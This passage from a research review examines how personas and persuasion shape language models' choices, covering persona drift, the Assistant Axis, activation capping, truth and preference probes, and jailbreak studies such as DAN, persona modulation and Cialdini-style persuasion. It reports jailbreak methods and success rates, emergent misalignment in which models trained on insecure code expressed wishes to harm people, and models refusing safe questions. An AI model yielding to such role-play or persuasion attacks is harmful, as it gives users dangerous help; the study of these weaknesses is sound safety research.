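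The study produced 3,846 decision points, and the main results use the 2,824 from characters who passed interviews checking that the persona was still present. Adherence ranged from 80% to 86% across the six models. But at about three-quarters of these points, the action the model chose without the persona was already one the persona accepted. Efficacy ranged from 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 18% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The results for GPT-5.5 were typical of most of the others.

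| GPT-5.5 | Action fits the persona | Action does not fit the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Same level without the persona | 69% | 6% |
| Different level without the persona | 17% | 8% |

GPT-5.5 chose the same level of force without the persona in 69% of cases. Someone who measured only adherence would have overstated the persona's effect by attributing 86% of the model's choices to it.

However, the 17% is a lower bound, because the replay removed the persona but kept the story so far, which the persona had already influenced. If Caspar has spent twelve rounds being loyal to Nell, a model continuing his story may keep him loyal with no persona at all. Zhang and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the share of choices the persona changed lies between efficacy and adherence, which for GPT-5.5 means between 17% and 86%. The finding that much of the apparent obedience needed no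 persona is therefore more secure than any exact figure for the persona's contribution. The labels are also uncertain. On one sample, efficacy was 18% when members of the team labelled it by hand and 25% when the judge model did.

Where the persona and the default disagreed, the default was more often the cautious one. The replayed stories also progressed less. Of 240 replays, 7 ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central tension. GPT-5.5 drifted the same way when it replayed all 40 stories without personas, which suggests that the model is the source. But some of the caution could be instruction following, because the acting prompt allowed the models to hesitate and wait, and prohibited adding drama for its own sake.

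The important exception came when a persona called for crossing a line. Five of the six models had the character cross it at 79% to 87% of such points, and GPT-5.5 did so at 64%. The models' default caution therefore did little to prevent this in the cases where it would matter most, at least in fiction. Here too, the persona was only part of the reason. Across all six models, characters crossed the line at 80% of these points with the persona and at 66% after the researchers had removed it, probably because the story itself was by then leading toward the same act.

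Asking a model about the values of its role evidently doesn't reveal whether those values will affect what it does. The persona of one character, Isolde, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she said so at every interview. Yet she backed down at a point that called for force, and so did the model without her persona. Across characters, the correlation between how well the interviews matched the persona's traits and how often the persona changed a choice was between −0.22 and +0.09, depending on the model.

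Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, also found that the model mattered more than the persona. They rotated personas among different open-weight models in simulated social networks and counted the comments each agent's posts received. In networks with four models, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 5.6%. This is weaker evidence about objectives, because comment counts measure how others responded to the posts and may mostly reflect writing style.

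Removing the persona shows how much it affects the model's choices, but not whether it changed the model's objective or gave it an instruction to follow. Many of the personas in *ANIMASK* came with explicit rules about what the character does in a conflict, so when a persona did change a choice, the model may simply have been applying a rule. The design would be a better test of objective shaping if the personas gave only an identity and didn't specify how the character behaves.

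### What happens in a long conversation

If a role gave a model a lasting objective, the role should keep influencing the choices left open by the prompt, however long the conversation runs, provided the role stays in the prompt. If the role is one influence among many in the text, its effect should weaken as the conversation gets longer.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models and eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds, with the role in the system prompt throughout. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others were ordinary requests for things like recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same test questions at each one.

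The models drifted back toward how they behaved without a role. Their replies became significantly less in character by about round 7 during ordinary requests, but only in the final rounds of the interviews. By the end, a program that looked for wording typical of either the characters or the default found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns. Larger models held their roles better, but they also drifted.

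Refusals changed in the same way. At the start, models with a role answered more unsafe questions than the same models without one, and their refusal rate then rose toward the default. In the interviews they also refused more of the safe questions, so the change wasn't purely an improvement in judgement.

The pressure to stay in character was not enough to maintain the role, but it may explain why the role lasted longer in the interviews, which kept eliciting in-character replies.

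Instructions can also weaken over a long conversation, so fading alone doesn't distinguish a changed objective from a followed instruction. Comparing voice with refusals is more informative. The prompt explicitly asked the models to speak in character but did not ask them to answer unsafe questions, and the persona's effects on voice and refusals both weakened as the conversation went on. This looks like a single influence fading, with no sign of a changed objective that outlasted the voice. The evidence covers fictional characters in program-generated conversations, so a role with a concrete goal might last longer.

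### Letting the model pick its own goal

Most experiments give a model a task and test how a role changes the way it does the task. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let players choose their own goals in a text game. After some practice, players take 144 turns, and on each one they pick one of six potions to brew and then guess its ingredients. They don't have to learn every recipe.

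The 175 people who had played the original version tended to explore, learn several recipes and then rehearse them. Most of the five models clearly behaved differently. For example, GPT-5 and the open-weight Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people while they could choose the potion. But their scores fell sharply in a surprise test on all six potions, because they had mostly repeated recipes they already knew.

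The researchers then told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as human participants and described the original experiment's conditions, including that the participants were university students. This had little effect overall. The main exception was Gemini, which overshot the human pattern by becoming less repetitive than people and rotating through the potions more regularly.

The prompt left the choice of potion open, so this is a fairly direct but narrow test of whether a role changes a model's goals. The role came with no stake or loyalty, and "act like a student in an experiment" gives little guidance about which potion to brew. A model might also try to imitate students but be wrong about how they play. The result shows that a role doesn't automatically change open choices, but it doesn't show what would happen with a role that favours one potion, such as a merchant who profits from it.

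### Whether "objective" adds anything

A sceptic can object that the word "objective" is unnecessary, because "behaviour conditional on a prompt" describes the text a model produces without suggesting that the model wants anything. It is also too easy to find a preference ranking that fits choices after the fact. If the gym model lies on Monday and tells the truth on Tuesday, for example, a preference for lying on Mondays would fit both choices.

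The objection is right about rankings that only redescribe what a model has already done. An effective objective is useful only if it predicts choices that the prompt left open, including choices we didn't use to infer the ranking. Suppose the false deadline leads us to think that the gym model ranks keeping a membership above informing the member. That ranking also predicts that the model won't mention the free option to pause a membership and will put the cancellation link at the end of its reply. If it does both, the ranking has given us information that the prompt didn't. If the model lies about the deadline but volunteers the pause option, the ranking is wrong, and "says the offer ends tonight when given this role" is the better description.

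The evil persona studied by Gilg and colleagues offers some support for describing the effect as a changed objective, because the persona changed the model's choices among thousands of tasks that its prompt did not list. This could still be compliance, because an instruction to be evil applies to almost any task. Gilg and colleagues argue against that reading, partly because changing the model's internal activity could make it choose tasks that went against its persona prompt.

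A harder test is whether a pattern learned from some questions holds for others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far this moved the log-odds of a model choosing answer A over answer B. The study covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of models, each a base model and a further-trained version of it. The researchers estimated how training had scaled the effects on 181 questions, then used this to predict the effects on 45 new ones.

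The effects after training were fairly predictable from the base model's effects. Multiplying all of the base model's effects by a single number accounted for roughly 64% to 79% of the squared size of the effects after training. Allowing a different multiplier for each attribute and type of question gave a clear but small further improvement in only two of the seven pairs. These predictions used the base model's response to each new question, which made them easier than predicting an open choice from a ranking alone.

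The multipliers also depended on the prompt's wording. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the persona prompts, fitting new multipliers worked better than rescaling the old ones in all six pairs they tested, although changing only the examples in the prompt often did little harm. A ranking inferred from one version of the gym's role prompt might therefore no longer hold after someone rewrites the prompt, even if both versions describe the same retention specialist. Anyone who relies on an effective objective to predict a model's behaviour should measure it again when the wording changes.

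## What a role changes inside the model

The tests so far infer a model's objective from its choices. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can also examine what happens between the prompt and the choice. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. If the activations for two kinds of text differ consistently, the average difference defines a direction, and researchers can measure how far new activations lie along it. They can also add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. A direction can predict a behaviour without causing it, so a change in behaviour under steering is better evidence of a cause than prediction alone.

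### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is a general theory of what such measurements should find. According to this theory, people who use a chatbot are mostly dealing with the Assistant, the character that post-training selects and refines, and the Assistant's traits explain most of what the chatbot does.

The theory predicts that a model trained to give a certain answer will become more like the sort of character who would give it. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit leads to broad misbehaviour. For example, models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people. Someone who sabotages code unasked is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. The broad misbehaviour does not appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for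 insecure code, a method called inoculation prompting.

Some of the evidence comes from ordinary behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors". When Claude Opus 4 was given an opening line of reasoning that mentioned a secret goal, it continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but the goal is standard in stories about dangerous AI.

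In a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o cited by Marks and colleagues, a pattern of internal activity grew stronger after training had made the model misbehave broadly. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering the model with it increased or reduced the misbehaviour. The training had apparently strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned.

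Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 said no when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then corrected itself, and some meaningless strings of text can make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a model portraying the Assistant badly, much as an author's ignorance can make a clever character say something wrong. That is plausible, but the theory becomes hard to refute if it can explain any out-of-character behaviour this way.

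### Whether anything lies behind the persona

Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has any agency outside the Assistant, meaning preferences about the future and behaviour that serves them.

On the "mask" reading, the model is an alien agent, often drawn as a tentacled monster called a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to imitate, since networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples. As companies do more post-training, models could become more likely to develop goals that belong to no character.

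The "operating system" reading holds that the model is like a simulation engine and that only the characters it runs have goals. One argument for this is that post-training mostly rewards behaviour that a helpful human-like character could show, and a network can probably adapt an existing character more easily than it can develop a new kind of agency. Post-trained models also still resemble base models outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a cat poem without that format, it treated the request as part of a code file and continued the file. If the model had goals separate from its character's, it might have shown them in that response.

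A model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, from a character with up-to-date knowledge to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. Neither character would be lying, but the system as a whole would deceive its users.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues complicates the simplest version of the operating system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and flips a coin to choose between them. The model had to continue the user's message instead of replying to it. In one example it wrote "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It showed the same tendency across 50 versions, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

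The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This fits the mask reading if the model itself has acquired those preferences, and it fits the operating system reading if the Assistant's traits have leaked into the model's other writing. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a post-trained model is purely a text predictor, but it doesn't settle which reading is right.

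If goals belong to characters, a new role can bring new goals. But if a single agent is behind every character, a new role changes only the character that agent plays, and some of the agent's own preferences might appear in every role.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured where the Assistant lies among other characters. They used three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role, which gave 1,200 answers for each of the 275 roles. A separate model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not at all in role. For each role with enough usable answers, the researchers averaged the activations across those answers to represent the role as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

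They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The direction that accounted for the most variation was very similar in all three models, with roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and roles such as bard and ghost at the other. The default Assistant was almost at one end of this direction and well away from the ends of the others.

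The Assistant Axis is a simpler measure of nearly the same thing:

v = average activation of the default Assistant − average activation of all fully played roles

Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. When Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant made role-play jailbreaks less effective. Without steering, these attacks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked without a role.

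Steering two base models toward the Assistant end of the axis also made them more likely to describe their purpose in terms of supportive professions such as therapy and consulting. This fits the claim that post-training builds the Assistant from helpful human characters the model learned in pretraining.

A model can also move along the axis when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 rounds. The three tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, particularly when users shared painful feelings or pressed the model to describe its inner experience. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% in how far the model had moved since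 its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before.

In one conversation, a prompt gave Qwen the role of an information broker for insider traders, which moved it far from the Assistant. A series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

Models that had moved further along the axis from their default Assistant persona tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though both roles were about equally far from the Assistant. The axis measures distance from the default, but not the character's goals.

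### Keeping activations near the Assistant

Lu and colleagues used the axis to build a safeguard called activation capping, which changes the activation h at a given layer as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activation h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the activation is at 12, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the activation is at 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the activation up to 10. Ordinary steering, by contrast, pushes every activation, including those already within the allowed range.

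The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of role and Assistant answers, which was roughly the Assistant's average position. They applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not drop overall.

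The reported reduction may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose this setting after trying many on the same tests. The attacks originally worked at least 65% of the time, so a reduction of that size would still leave more than a quarter of them successful. In one example, Qwen under capping still accepted the role of information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. A model can evidently keep much of a role while dropping its harmful aims. Lu and colleagues did not test leading commercial models or reasoning models.

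### A persona direction and a refusal direction

A role might make a model comply by weakening its tendency to refuse, or by adding a separate influence that competes with refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found evidence of the second. Their main results are for Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running internal state. Most well-known language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier tokens.

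The researchers calculated a refusal direction from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They calculated a persona direction from the change in activations when role-play text was added to a harmful prompt. The two directions were somewhat opposed, with a cosine of −0.30 (1 means the same direction and −1 means exact opposites). They then strengthened refusal, suppressed the persona, or did both while the model was under a role-play attack.

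| Change to Falcon-Mamba-7B | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% |
| Both | 17.5% |

Strengthening refusal was not enough, apparently because the model could still return to character. In a version that strengthened refusal at several layers, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, but some of them then returned to character and complied. Suppressing the persona alone removed this tendency but did not strengthen refusal.

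The two changes together also stopped more attacks than their separate effects would predict. If each had shifted the log-odds of an attack succeeding by a fixed amount, about 35% of attacks would have succeeded with both in place, twice the actual rate. The model probably keeps refusing for longer when the text isn't steering it back into a character.

This remedy does not generalise well. On Mistral-7B, a transformer, both changes together reduced attack success only from 86.0% to 51.0%, and the remedy failed on two models with other designs. In one test on Mistral, strengthening refusal alone raised attack success from 63.5% to 78.0%. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Persona Non Grata* that the relationship between personality and refusal directions varies between models, and that a personality that is safe when set by a prompt can be unsafe when set by steering.

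Refusals also depend on how the model represents the user. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues found that steering this representation could affect refusals more than steering refusal directly. Together, these results make it unlikely that a single refusal direction can explain all of a role's effects.

### How deeply a model adopts a persona

A model can claim to be Lord Voldemort and still refuse to help with anything villainous. In *Personascope*, a work in progress from June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues therefore score adoption depth and value drift separately. Adoption depth is how consistently a model claims to be the character, including when asked to drop the role. Value drift is mostly how far its answers to harmful requests and moral questions move toward harm.

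Researchers gave GPT-4.1 a Voldemort persona in four ways: with examples in the prompt, with a two-sentence system prompt, and with two kinds of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version prompted with examples refused and the other three gave advice. The system prompt produced at least as deep an identity as fine-tuning did.

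Across all the models and personas, models often adopted a persona deeply with little change in their values, but their values never drifted substantially unless they had adopted the persona. A Marie Curie persona was adopted deeply with almost no drift. A mystical persona called Spiral was also adopted deeply, and it refused all 40 harmful requests. Like the interviews in *ANIMASK*, this suggests that a model's description of its character poorly predicts what it will do. Models also differed greatly in how readily they took on a role. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96 out of 1, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.35.

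These scores are provisional. Most are based on eight samples per question, and wording mattered so much that one score fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one. Value drift also doesn't measure harmless changes in preference. If the Curie persona made a model choose physics tasks over cooking tasks every time, the model's effective objective would change, but its value drift would stay near zero.

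### Whether a model in a role represents its claims as true

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists no longer believe in. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether such a role changes what a model represents as true or only what it says.

The researchers used 15 historical personas, 10 of them real people and 5 general types. For each one, they wrote 120 statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would probably have rejected. All the statements are false today, so a difference between the two groups should reflect the persona rather than a general tendency to accept falsehoods. The researchers ran most of the tests on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main ones on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

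The personas were created with a system prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, or character training. Character training is more thorough. It teaches a model a written account of a character's voice and worldview, then trains it on descriptions of itself as that character. Models with emergent misalignment were studied for comparison.

A probe trained on the activations for 800 true and 800 false statements measured represented truth. On its scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, so a rise of 0.05 is a twentieth of the distance from a typical falsehood to a typical truth. Plausible falsehoods can start well above 0. After fine-tuning, false statements that a persona would have believed scored 0.43 on Llama, and statements that were true both in the persona's time and now scored 0.86.

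The researchers also ran two behavioural tests. In the first, they presented a false claim as the model's own statement, told the model that many experts disagreed, and checked whether it stood by the claim. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it. The results below are for Llama.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
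|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A system prompt made the model identify as the persona every time but, like the biographical examples and the fine-tuning, barely changed what the model represented as true. The prompt's small effect was selective. For all 15 personas, falsehoods the person would have believed kept higher scores than similar ones the person would have rejected. Character training went further and, on Llama, also lowered the scores of modern truths that the person's era had rejected.

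Emergent misalignment changed both represented truth and behaviour, although the misaligned Llama gave clearly misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions. The comparison with role-play isn't quite fair, because the 0.28 rise comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, the categories that changed most. The difference in the challenge test is stronger evidence because that test covered all 13 categories of statement.

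Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure how plausible or coherent a statement seems, not whether the model treats it as true. The probe's accuracy also varies by layer. In one late layer of Llama, it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time in the chat format, but in some middle layers it did no better than chance. Emergent misalignment shifted the truth direction, so the researchers had to train new probes for the altered models.

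The probe predicts behaviour to some extent. In the fine-tuned persona models, the chance that a model defended a statement rose from about 7% when the statement's probe score was one standard deviation below the mean to 27% when it was one standard deviation above. This modest relationship gives some reason to think that the probe measures something relevant to belief.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed long, prewritten conversations to Gemma 3 27B as though it had taken part in them. In one, the AI character described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Afterwards, false answers about the conversation's subject scored higher than true ones on the model's "factuality" direction. The direction's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, but on general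 science questions it fell only from 99% to 95%.

The researchers fitted the direction partly on conversations in which the model was told to give the opposite of every correct answer, so that the direction would track facts and not just the expected reply, but it still flipped. When the model played both sides of an argument about AI consciousness, its ratings shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story about a conscious AI had much less effect, so the model's apparent part in the conversation evidently mattered more than the subject.

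Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swings as role-play rather than lasting changes in belief, which fits Sturgeon and colleagues' view that role-play leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. But the swings show that role-play can sometimes change the activations that a truth probe reads. If an operator relied on such a probe to catch a chatbot lying, a long conversation in character could make the probe unreliable on the subjects where the chatbot was most likely to say something false.

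### Why shallow beliefs do not mean shallow goals

The work on historical personas suggests that prompted roles may have little effect on a model's beliefs, but they could still change its objectives. A human actor can work hard to win a scene for a character without sharing the character's beliefs. Similarly, the gym's retention model could represent the correct deadline and still state a false one to keep members. A truth probe that found the correct date would rule out a mistaken belief. It could not show whether the role had changed how the model ranks outcomes or the model was just following an instruction, because the model could represent the correct date in both cases.

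The closest thing to a probe for goals is the "preference vector" from Gilg and colleagues. They measured each task's utility from a model's choices between pairs of tasks, then trained a probe to predict that utility from the model's activations while it read the task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B.

The readings changed with the role. In Gemma, harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones under the default Assistant and lower under the evil persona. A comparison probe given only the text of the same conversations showed no reversal, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the change. When the researchers steered Gemma by adding the vector to one task and subtracting it from the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about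 1% of the time.

The vector appears to track the current character's preferences rather than a fixed idea of what is good. Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on the Assistant, but it partly predicted the evil persona's preferences (correlation 0.24), even though these ran slightly against the Assistant's own. Steering in the positive direction made the evil persona's open-ended answers more evil but had no such effect on the Assistant's. This is roughly what we would expect to see inside the model if a role can change its effective objective.

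The vector predicts which of two tasks a model will choose, but the experiments don't show whether it would also detect an outcome that a model pursues over many steps, such as a retained membership, so it can't yet be treated as a probe for goals. It also separates true statements from false ones, so it doesn't measure preference alone. Steering with it had no comparable effect on Qwen, and the Assistant's probe did not work on a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic.

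Gilg and colleagues also used their probes to look for the hidden agent of the mask reading. If one agent lay behind every persona, probes trained on different personas might all have pointed toward a common set of preferences. They found no clear sign of this, which slightly favours the operating system reading. But they tested only a handful of personas, most of them prompted, and could have missed an agent whose preferences didn't concern everyday tasks.

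## What role-play and persuasion attacks show

Most of the evidence on how roles affect safety training comes from attacks. Researchers take a request that a model should refuse, add a role or an argument, and count how often the model answers. Because they always request the forbidden act, the success rate alone can't show whether the added text changed the model's objective or made it more obedient, as in the gym example. The content of that text, and what the researchers compared it with, can still make some explanations more likely.

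### Early role-play attacks

The best-known early attack was a persona called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, an imaginary AI without restrictions that users asked ChatGPT to play. *Do Anything Now* (2023) studied jailbreak prompts that were already circulating among users. DAN had hardly any character beyond ignoring the rules, so playing it well meant almost the same thing as answering forbidden requests. Its success is therefore easy to explain as instruction following outweighing safety training. According to a Croatian news report, Dnevnik.hr's *Napad koji ne izgleda kao napad*, companies soon patched the most obvious of these holes, and later attempts relied more on gradual persuasion.

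In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) measured toxic language instead of refusals. They gave ChatGPT 90 personas through the system prompt and had it write about 123 subjects, including genders and races. With some personas, the text was up to six times as toxic as ChatGPT's default. The persona prompt specified only whose way of speaking to copy. ChatGPT's opinion of the persona strongly influenced how toxic the text became, so the model seems to have based the rest of the portrayal on what it associated with that person. The toxic text could still be imitation, since some people do talk abusively.

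Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, automated the search for a suitable role. They used a language model to write prompts that steered GPT-4 toward personalities willing to comply with harmful requests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 42.5% of the time, compared with 0.23% without a persona. The personas multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 320, far more than the factor of 20 in the earlier invented example. Because the method searched for willing personalities, the result shows that an effective role can often be found, but it is little evidence of what an arbitrary role would do.

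Current models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. Two of the four leading systems in FAR.AI's July 2026 test withstood every attack, but role-play still worked at least 65% of the time on the three open-weight models that Lu and colleagues studied.

Some models will argue for harmful positions without a jailbreak. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked recent models to do this on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Adding almost any role to those requests would therefore have shown a high success rate on Gemini, even though the role didn't cause the compliance.

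### Forty ways to persuade a model

Persuasion attacks usually give the model a reason to comply without changing its identity. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 techniques from social science, such as logical appeals, expert endorsements and threats, and grouped them into 13 strategies. They used a language model to rewrite harmful requests with each technique. GPT-4 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success.

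The first experiment tested GPT-3.5 with 33,600 rewritten versions of 42 requests. GPT-3.5 refused all 42 in their plain form but answered some rewritten versions in each of the 14 risk categories. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities worked more than 60% of the time in certain categories, while threats generally worked poorly. All the techniques added fluent text to the same requests, so these differences suggest that the content of the argument mattered, not just the extra words.

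The second experiment used 50 requests and five models. Each trial went through the techniques until one succeeded or all 40 had failed, and each request got up to ten trials. After three trials, the attacks had succeeded on 68% of requests with Llama 2, 86% with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. After ten, the rates were 92%, 94% and 92%.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that stronger models may be more susceptible to persuasion, possibly because they understand it better. The evidence for this is thin. The attacks succeeded on more requests with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5 after one trial, but on only one more after three trials and one fewer after ten. The test used 50 requests, too few to distinguish a small difference from chance. None of the attacks succeeded on either of two Claude models after three trials, so whatever Anthropic did differently in training evidently mattered far more than the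 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### The Wharton experiments

Researchers at the Wharton business school ran the largest experiments on persuasion, comparing each persuasive prompt with a control prompt. They tested seven principles described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was on the team. The principles are that people tend to defer to experts (authority), stay consistent with what they have already agreed to (commitment), help people they like (liking), return favours (reciprocity), value what is running out (scarcity), do what others do (social proof), and favour members of their own group (unity).

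For the preliminary study in *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Security Boulevard's *gpt 4o mini falls for psychological manipulation* (2025) reports that compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug.

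The main study in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) used only requests about drug synthesis, because insulting a user who has asked for it does very little harm. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. There were 500 conversations for each combination of model, persuasion principle, substance (six in all) and prompt version, for a total of 126,000. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

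| Principle | Insult, GPT-4o mini (control to persuasion) | Drug synthesis, three newer models (control to persuasion) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% to 72% | 25% to 35% |
| Commitment | 19% to 100% | 47% to 83% |
| Liking | 28% to 50% | 19% to 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% to 23% | 24% to 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% to 85% | 54% to 63% |
| Social proof | 90% to 96% | 57% to 76% |
| Unity | 2% to 47% | 23% to 45% |

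The principles clearly affected these models, but the study's design limits what the 16-point increase means. The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Going by the earlier worked example, the same persuasion would probably add far fewer points to a request that models almost always refuse. The compliance rates also include partial answers, which named some ingredients but left out details such as quantities.

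The control rates in the right-hand column range from 19% to 57%, even though every row covers the same models and substances. Changes in supposedly neutral wording therefore made a difference of up to 38 percentage points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. This doesn't undermine the comparison within each row, since each persuasive prompt had its own control, but it means the rows can't be used to rank the principles, as Meincke and colleagues also warn.

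Commitment had the largest effect, but its control was the weakest. In the published example, the persuasive version began with an easier request that the model granted, while the control was just the question with nothing before it. Part of the increase could therefore have come from having any earlier exchange. Across the other six principles, average compliance rose from about 34% to 46%, so persuasion still had an effect, though a smaller one.

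Newer models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. According to the researchers interviewed in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), compliance fell sharply when a model detected a tactic, so they had to make their appeals subtler. They also said that telling a model about a survey of people made it more likely to comply, whereas telling it about a survey of AIs had no effect. The two appeals had the same form, so if the result holds up, the models were responding to human opinion in particular.

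### A later test with more controls

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the door-in-the-face technique, which the Wharton team had left out. Someone using it makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 experiment on people, 50.0% agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller one.

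Jordan ran the technique on nine models in August 2026, using 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. These requests were not dangerous, but models often refused them. Each model received every request ten times under each of four conditions: alone, after a harmless question that the model answered, after a larger version that the model was expected to refuse, or after an equally extreme request on a different subject. The table gives the share of requests answered in the first three conditions for five of the models.

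| Model | Request alone | After a harmless question | After refusing a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The technique more than doubled compliance in Claude Opus 5 and also raised it in three other Claude models. It lowered compliance in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the small changes in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance. Jordan had selected the requests partly because Opus 5 sometimes refused them, but this doesn't explain why the models responded differently, since Gemini 3.1 Pro started at a similar rate and its compliance fell.

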